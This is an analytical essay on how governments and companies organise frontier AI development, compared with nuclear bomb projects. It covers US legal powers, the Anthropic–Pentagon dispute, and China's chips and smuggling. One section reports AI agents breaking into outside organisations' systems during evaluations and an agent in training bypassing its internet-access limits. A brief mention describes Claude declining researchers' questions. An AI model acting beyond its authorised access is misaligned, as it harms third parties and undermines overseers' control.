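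Kampani points out that political leaders are generalists and cannot tell whether an expert is any good. In open science, other experts can judge, but a secret weapons project cuts itself off from them. Argentina's president Juan Perón put his nuclear programme in the hands of Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, and in 1951 wrongly announced publicly that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón's mistake was to trust a scientist too much, so leaders who respect experts also need some way of choosing them.

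Matthew Fuhrmann questioned the link between a state's type and how it treats scientists. He considered Stalin's Soviet Union neo-patrimonial, yet its bomb project took only four years. The United States was faster still but does not score especially high on the book's index of government capacity. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people, such as Nie, can overcome. He had argued elsewhere that Soviet communism was bureaucratic enough to be good at big science, and that Soviet physicists kept their professional autonomy inside Stalin's project.

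With enough exceptions of this kind, the theory could explain any result. The classification in Fuhrmann's review allows a rough check. He lists ten states whose low index scores suggest neo-patrimonial tendencies: Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia. Four of them got the bomb, five failed and Iran's case was open. Of the seven other states on the full list, six succeeded and only South Korea gave up. The pattern favours Hymans's theory even with India and China counted against it, although he calls the index very crude. The richer industrial states in the second group also had other advantages, which is why Fuhrmann wanted the case studies to test rival explanations more seriously.

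The two also disagreed about foreign assistance, a subject on which Fuhrmann and Matthew Kroenig had each written a book. Fuhrmann thinks that civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely, and that states such as Iraq and Libya would have done better with more of it. Hymans holds that outside help greatly benefits well-run projects but does far less for badly run ones and can even harm them. Many Yugoslav scientists trained in the West and stayed there, and when President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, he lacked the people to build it. Fuhrmann could think of few other cases like it.

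Hibbs distinguishes the claim that good management matters from the book's far more ambitious general theory of why projects succeed or fail. The case histories illustrate the first claim, and the evidence for it is good. The general theory rests on 17 cases, few of which anyone has studied in enough depth.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Hymans says that neo-patrimonial states usually take much longer and fail more often, but he never claimed that personal rule prevents success. Pakistan and North Korea fit his description, since both succeeded but took 18 and 29 years respectively, more than twice the early average.

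Pakistan also had help that few other countries could arrange. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for URENCO, a European uranium-enrichment company, and brought home stolen information about its centrifuges. Pakistan therefore had both a design and a man who understood it, which is more than Libya got when it later bought from Khan. Pakistan still took many years to produce an operational weapon.

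North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely fizzled, although American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that the country already had one or two bombs. Hymans counts the second test, in 2009, as its first minimal success. In 2012 he told Keck that the Kim family's management style had greatly slowed the work, and he called the result a measly capability. That description is now out of date, because North Korea tested four more devices between 2013 and 2017, and most outside estimates put the last one above 100 kilotons, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Hymans was right that the project was slow, but its pace in the first decades was a poor guide to its later progress. A ruler who can withstand the consequences and keep the same project going for 30 years can apparently make up for a good deal of mismanagement.

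### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI, like a bomb project, depends on the judgement of specialists, which their leader cannot easily check. This is the similarity that matters most to Hymans's theory. An engineer who knows that a training run is going wrong must be able to say so before it uses up months of computing time. A ruler who demands a giant run by a national holiday could get the same kind of answer Obeidi gave Kamel. Patronage can also send chips to a well-connected company instead of a good one, which may be a problem in Russia. In China, controls on AI researchers could weaken the sense of autonomy that Nie protected.

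Governments ran the bomb projects, but private companies build most frontier AI models. A company's customers can leave if its model is bad, and its researchers can often move to a rival. Competition also lets a ruler compare several teams that have no reason to cover for one another, which Saddam could not do. Kamel wasted effort by making teams duplicate each other's work, but AI companies duplicate their rivals' work all the time and the field still advances quickly. A neo-patrimonial ruler might therefore get good AI by leaving capable companies alone. If he forces one of them to work under an appointee like Kamel, the nuclear cases become much more relevant.

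AI developers have also published some of their methods, though this may help new projects less than it seems. Most of the basic science of the bomb was public by the 1970s, yet the success rate of bomb projects fell. Published methods help a team that can already use them, much as Soviet assistance helped China.

A more important difference is that a finished AI model can be copied. Libya's centrifuges were useless until somebody could assemble and run them, whereas anyone with suitable chips and ordinary technical skill can use an open-weight model. A badly managed state can therefore have a capable AI system without fixing its management. This also gives frightened engineers a new way to deceive their ruler. They could make small changes to a foreign model, give it a patriotic name and present it as their own. It would work when he tried it, so he might not discover the truth until he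 asked them for a better one.

Delay also does more harm to an AI project. An atomic bomb that takes 18 years to build can still destroy a city, so Pakistan's project could be slow and still succeed. An AI team that finishes even three years after its rivals has only an old model. Mismanagement that would only have delayed a bomb could therefore keep a leader from ever reaching the AI frontier.

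## The United States: most of the capability, held by companies

The United States built the first atomic bomb in a government project, at laboratories and factories under army control, but it has no equivalent project for AI. Five companies do most of the country's frontier work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through DeepMind), Meta and xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The president leads the state with by far the most AI chips, but the people who can use them to build a frontier model work for companies rather than the government.

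### What the companies have and what the government has

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had between 600,000 and 700,000. The totals for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are harder to estimate because their parent companies also use the same chips for other work. Epoch guesses that DeepMind used a little less than half of the roughly four million H100-equivalents Google had running, and that Meta's laboratory had less than OpenAI. These figures are more tentative than most of Epoch's work, but even large errors would not change the comparison with the government.

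El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest publicly owned AI machine in 2025, though its main purpose is simulating nuclear weapons. It has about 44,500 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that it has 22% of the performance of xAI's largest cluster. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take El Capitan about 11 months. OpenAI's chips would finish it in under nine days if they could all work on the same run at once.

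The hardware gap may narrow. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. OpenAI trained Astra on a similar number. But Nvidia and Oracle are due to build Solstice, and Argonne would still need a team that had trained a frontier model before. The government's main programme for using AI in science, the Genesis Mission, also relies on companies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025) lists OpenAI and Nvidia among companies that had signed agreements, already had projects with the Energy Department or its laboratories, or wanted to join.

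### What a president can order

The easiest way for a president to get advanced AI is to buy it from a company. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Such a contract lets the military use a model but gives it little say in what the company trains next.

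A president can also use export controls to decide which foreign buyers get American chips. He has much less power over what a company trains or releases at home. Trump signed an order on the review of frontier models in June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026), so it probably did not threaten their plans. Several months later, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argued that American authorities still had no legal power to stop a company from deploying a dangerous model.

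The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, comes closest to letting a president give an AI company orders. Its main section contains two powers, which Rozenshtein (2026) treats separately in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. One lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders. Agencies use this regularly, including for software. The other lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. As written, that could include chips and data centres. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let a president use it.

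Much would depend on whether the company already makes what the government wants. If the government demanded an existing model without the usage limits in the company's contract, Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording would arguably favour the government. Demanding that the company retrain the model to remove its restrictions would be much more like demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover. The company could also claim that its training choices are speech protected by the First Amendment. Even if the government won, the company's own engineers would have to do the retraining, and a judge could not easily tell whether they had done it well.

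Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the latest extension ran only through September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support.

A president cannot take over a company without authority from Congress. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such authority. Congress could nationalise an AI company by law, but the Constitution would require the government to pay a fair price. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited by Common Dreams. That is more than a quarter of annual federal spending.

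### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Trump administration tested some of these powers in 2026. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the military under terms that prohibited using it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree.

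Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work. As Rozenshtein noted, these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is too risky to use.

Amodei refused on 26 February. According to Lawfare, the administration then apparently dropped the first threat and carried out the second. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and on 6 March his department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Trump banned the company from the whole government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The dates come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

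The order to contractors could have done the most damage. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the order had forced them to drop Anthropic to keep their Pentagon business, Anthropic might have lost the chips it needed for its next model. Instead, both signed large new compute deals with Anthropic in April, according to Epoch AI.

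The courts have split over the designation. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down the designation made under one law and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law.

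The two laws seem to set different tests. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the San Francisco case requires a bad motive, while the majority in the Washington case thought a reasonable fear of the product failing was enough under the law there. The government pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had said its terms did not allow. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case required hostile intent too.

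On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So far, the government has won the right to stop using Claude and to keep it out of its contractors' defence work. It has not made Anthropic supply Claude for the disputed uses, and it never tried the Defense Production Act in court. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the government issued its ultimatum. A laboratory with fewer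 private customers might have given in to the government.

The Pentagon could also do without Claude. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work by February, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of what a president would do if only one company had a model that the military badly needed.

### Pauses and a voluntary accord

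In 2026 several laboratories also slowed development or withheld models without a government order. Anthropic limited its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and big technology companies, and added 150 organisations in June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

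OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

The companies chose these pauses and could decide when to end them. Their finances may make future pauses harder. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, so it would owe more than $400 billion even if it stopped training.

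Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that both men wanted more government involvement, though neither proposed nationalisation. Trump, however, had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. CBS News reported that he said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

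Three days later he signed a voluntary accord with Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, four days after the company lost its appeal against Trump's government. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. The accord seems to have no legal force, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

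On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI" and has ordered federal agencies to use it. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders also warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and one leader, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system.

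The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's purpose as coordinating law enforcement, protecting American AI from misuse and supporting innovation.

On 3 December members of Clayton's group met the six companies. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the promises easier to check, but the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

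Congress could turn the promises into law, though Trump could veto the bill. Democrats won majorities in the November midterm elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the technology companies.

### Proposals for a state-run project

Some people have argued that the state should run AGI development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, with the companies joining more or less voluntarily. He argued that a start-up could not protect its secrets from Chinese spies, and that no company head should command a technology that might decide a war.

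In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The programme would still depend heavily on companies. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data-centre firms through long-term contracts, and the Pentagon would give the programme's supplies top priority.

The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison for a state AGI project, which would have to take its people and chips from the laboratories that are already ahead. That might slow those laboratories down for a year or more while the project got organised. In 1942 no private company was close to building an atomic bomb, so the army was not taking staff from a laboratory that was already ahead.

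People proposed other forms of state ownership in 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, suggested that a company whose product could do unlimited damage would face unlimited lawsuits and might have to ask the government to take it over, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*. He also thought the company's value would collapse if it handed over half its shares. Nationalisation might then cost the government much less than $2 trillion, but it would also destroy the value of the shares that help keep researchers at the company.

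A smaller federal stake would be less disruptive. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked Republicans for supporting government stakes in private companies after years of denouncing socialism. Such a stake might give the government a share of the profits and perhaps a board seat, but it would not give officials the skill to direct a training run.

Opponents of a state-run project worry about both power and war. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond if the United States tried to gain a lasting advantage, and that China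 might sabotage the project.

State ownership would also remove the kind of resistance Anthropic offered. If Claude had belonged to a government laboratory, Hegseth could have set its permitted uses himself, and people who objected would have had to persuade him or resign. Whether that is a benefit depends on how much one trusts the current president, and any project would probably outlast him. Aschenbrenner's point about spies seems to matter most for companies with weak security, but the government could require better security as a condition of its contracts without owning the companies.

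### The people who can leave

A government that nationalised a laboratory would get its buildings, contracts and model weights, but the researchers could resign. Several senior OpenAI employees, for example, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's board had full legal authority over the company, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge within five days.

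Companies compete hard for top AI researchers. Epoch AI recounts that in 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered them enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to them. Most civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. The nuclear weapons laboratories can pay more because contractors run them. An AGI project could copy that arrangement, but it would still have to compete with the shares that companies offer.

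Money does not always decide what employees do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. In July more than 1,100 employees had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's September essay has a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so the letter may have influenced him, though he could have reached the same view without it.

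It is hard to say how much of the workforce the letter represents. If a third of the signatories worked closely on large training runs, they would make up about 12% of the earlier guess of 3,000 such people worldwide. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job. But a president who wanted to speed up AI development by decree would be relying on some of the people who signed.

A state project would lose more staff if it were secret. Many of the best researchers at American institutions come from China, and requiring security clearances would exclude many of them, as well as other foreign citizens. A company can hire them as long as they have visas.

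Staff pressure has its limits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. But in 2026 the Pentagon easily found eight AI companies for its classified networks. Researchers also have power partly because a rival will hire them. If the government took over all five laboratories at once, those who objected would have to join a smaller company, move abroad or leave the field, so more of them might stay.

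## China: its chips, researchers and laboratories

Outside the United States, only China has several laboratories close to the AI frontier. Like the American laboratories, they are mostly companies, but they have far fewer chips. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only a little more than OpenAI alone could use. China bought some of these chips legally, made some itself and smuggled in the rest. Its companies also rent chips in other countries.

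### What the United States lets China buy

The United States first restricted particular companies, including Huawei, the telecoms group that is now China's leading designer of AI chips, which it blacklisted in 2019. Broad controls followed on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, says the 2022 controls are meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips within the limits, the H800 and later the H20.

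The bureau tightened the rules in October 2023, partly to stop Chinese companies from ordering restricted chips through affiliates abroad. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, a component of nearly all fast AI chips, and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment (Covington, 2024). In January 2025 it published a rule on how factories that make chips for other companies should check their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

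In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

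The H20 had a similar history. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) recounts that the US Commerce Department froze orders in April 2025 by requiring a licence, and that Nvidia announced in July that sales could resume. China then restricted imports of the chip. It had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the freeze, but they are so slow that they added only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

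By April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the export control rules had loosened again, but that the effect on shipments was uncertain. That effect would depend largely on the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also more than double China's stock.

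In June 2026 the bureau issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Beijing objected, but lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

### Chips made in China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, that figure reaches only 6%.

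Memory is the tightest limit at present. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that supplies their data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. CXMT, China's largest memory company, was making very little HBM at the start of 2026.

Before the December 2024 rule took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one or two million Ascend chips, but Epoch expects this supply to run out in 2026. It estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for that year, only 240,000 contain Chinese HBM, 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 750,000 use slower memory that CXMT can make in volume. Huawei therefore designed this last version mainly for the part of running a model that needs the least memory bandwidth.

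The other problem is making the logic dies. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's on a similar process. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

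Huawei has at times got around SMIC's limits by having TSMC make its chips. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than two million Ascend dies to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. TSMC says it complied with the rules. Huawei's recent output may therefore overstate what China can make without foreign parts.

Weak software widens the gap in practice. Developers complain that CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is unstable and poorly documented, whereas Nvidia has been refining its equivalent, CUDA, since 2007. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch's data were trained on Western hardware.

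Software is probably the easiest of these problems for China to fix by itself. Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find the faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei can use their reports to improve it. Huawei also tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but chips far apart in such a large network may have to wait for each other's data.

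Several other Chinese companies make AI chips. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025 (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). A laboratory can't easily add these chips to a Huawei cluster for one big training run, because the makers use different software and networks. But it can use them for experiments or to serve customers, and keep its better chips for training.

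### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. One starts with the supply of chips leaving legitimate channels. The alleged smuggling described in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 adds up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this number because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the trade, most likely about a quarter. The resulting median is 530,000.

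The other method starts with the black market inside China. Reporters had counted dozens of sellers, many selling dozens of chips a month and some with orders for hundreds or thousands. Epoch multiplied plausible numbers of sellers by plausible sales per seller, then added an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000. The final estimate combines the two methods, with more weight on the legal and press cases.

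Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to contain tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips than it imported. If the missing Megaspeed chips are found outside China, the evidence for large-scale smuggling will be much weaker.

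Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, were somewhat lower but well within Epoch's range. The three are not independent, however, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of its method. Trade statistics are a better check. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference could have other causes, but it is about what one would expect if smugglers were lying to Malaysian customs.

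### Rented chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips can rent them in other countries. The 2023 rule barred exports of chips to third countries for any entity headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres soon spread across Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and that much of Malaysia's new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

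The United States moved to close this route on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that it knows will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Operators who already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

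"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 H100s. With that many chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 53 years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between connected sites does not avoid the limit. A laboratory could presumably still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would help it serve customers or run experiments, but not pre-train a large model.

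The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will use them. The bureau will judge applications for rented compute case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), so the rule isn't a complete ban. It exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

Its legal basis is open to question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had pressed Congress for a new law on remote access. The bureau now says the 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, which would mean that some data centres have been breaking the law for years. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts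 that this will surprise many companies in the region.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the bureau described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is very unusual.

Nvidia had already tried a much milder limit than the government's. In early November it told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said the new restrictions and American efforts against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, as The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reported. He also expected them to make Chinese companies more determined to switch to domestic chips.

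### What a laboratory can train on Chinese chips

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses only Ascend chips. Company statements and satellite pictures of its cooling towers suggest that it had about 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger's chips and servers need roughly 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 50% more than a real H100.

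A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 14.5 million chip-days. Horinger could do it in about 180 days if its chips worked together as well as Nvidia's, but they probably don't. Cunningham assumes that large Ascend runs reach 30% of peak speed, based on a result that Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 chips. At 30% instead of 40%, Horinger would take about 240 days. Cunningham also assumes that failures and restarts leave only 40–75% of the time for useful training, which would stretch the run to roughly 10–20 months. Epoch considers training runs worthwhile only up to about nine months.

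The site also consists of separate buildings in two zones, which Huawei opened at different times. All the buildings would have to be used for the same run, and their other users would have to wait.

DeepSeek seems to have far fewer Huawei chips than that. According to a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Bloomberg reported that the leak had frustrated him, which suggests that the transcript is genuine, but the chip numbers are unconfirmed.

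Cunningham thinks the four-to-one ratio is reasonable for answering users, because that work depends heavily on memory speed. For training, he estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much work as an Ascend chip. The 16,000 accelerators could probably serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its reinforcement learning, in which a model spends most of its time generating answers. If each does half the work of an H100, they would need about five years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

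DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, and Reuters reported that the company had used Huawei chips for some of the training. This may have been only reinforcement learning. The leaked remarks don't show whether DeepSeek also used the chips for pre-training, which is far more demanding.

Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese accelerators, more than 50,000 of them. Fortune (2026) quotes the analyst Paul Triolo as saying that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022".

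The parameter count makes the run sound bigger than it was. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

$$6\times(48\times10^{9})\times(35\times10^{12}) \approx 1.0\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute and probably less than half of GPT-4's. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days on 50,000 chips. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take the cluster about four and a half years.

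Meituan did not name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham considers the account technically feasible and consistent, though nobody outside Meituan can verify it. The company says the training run finished without going back to an earlier saved version, but has not published how long it took, how often chips failed or what share of the chips' maximum speed it used. LongCat scores well below the leading models in independent tests.

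If Meituan's account is true, a Chinese company can now keep tens of thousands of domestic chips training one model for weeks. That would be an advance on DeepSeek's failure with R2. In that case, export controls can make Chinese training slower and more expensive but can no longer stop it.

### Who runs the laboratories

China's best-known laboratories have different origins. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money and chips from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. A team inside Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that also designs AI chips, develops the Qwen models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, originally called Zhipu, in 2019. Moonshot's founders include Yang Zhilin, who has an American doctorate.

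Staff at Chinese laboratories depend less on foreign training than one might expect. In 2025 researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had only ever studied and worked in China, so DeepSeek could evidently recruit most of its researchers without bringing anyone home from abroad. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, so the Brookings claim that everyone behind DeepSeek's famous model had studied only in China may be too strong.

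Epoch AI examined more than 1,600 job advertisements from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba, and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia chips while exploring Chinese alternatives. That reliance may be weakening. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed itself. This would be a more important step than Meituan's if the models are competitive with the best American ones.

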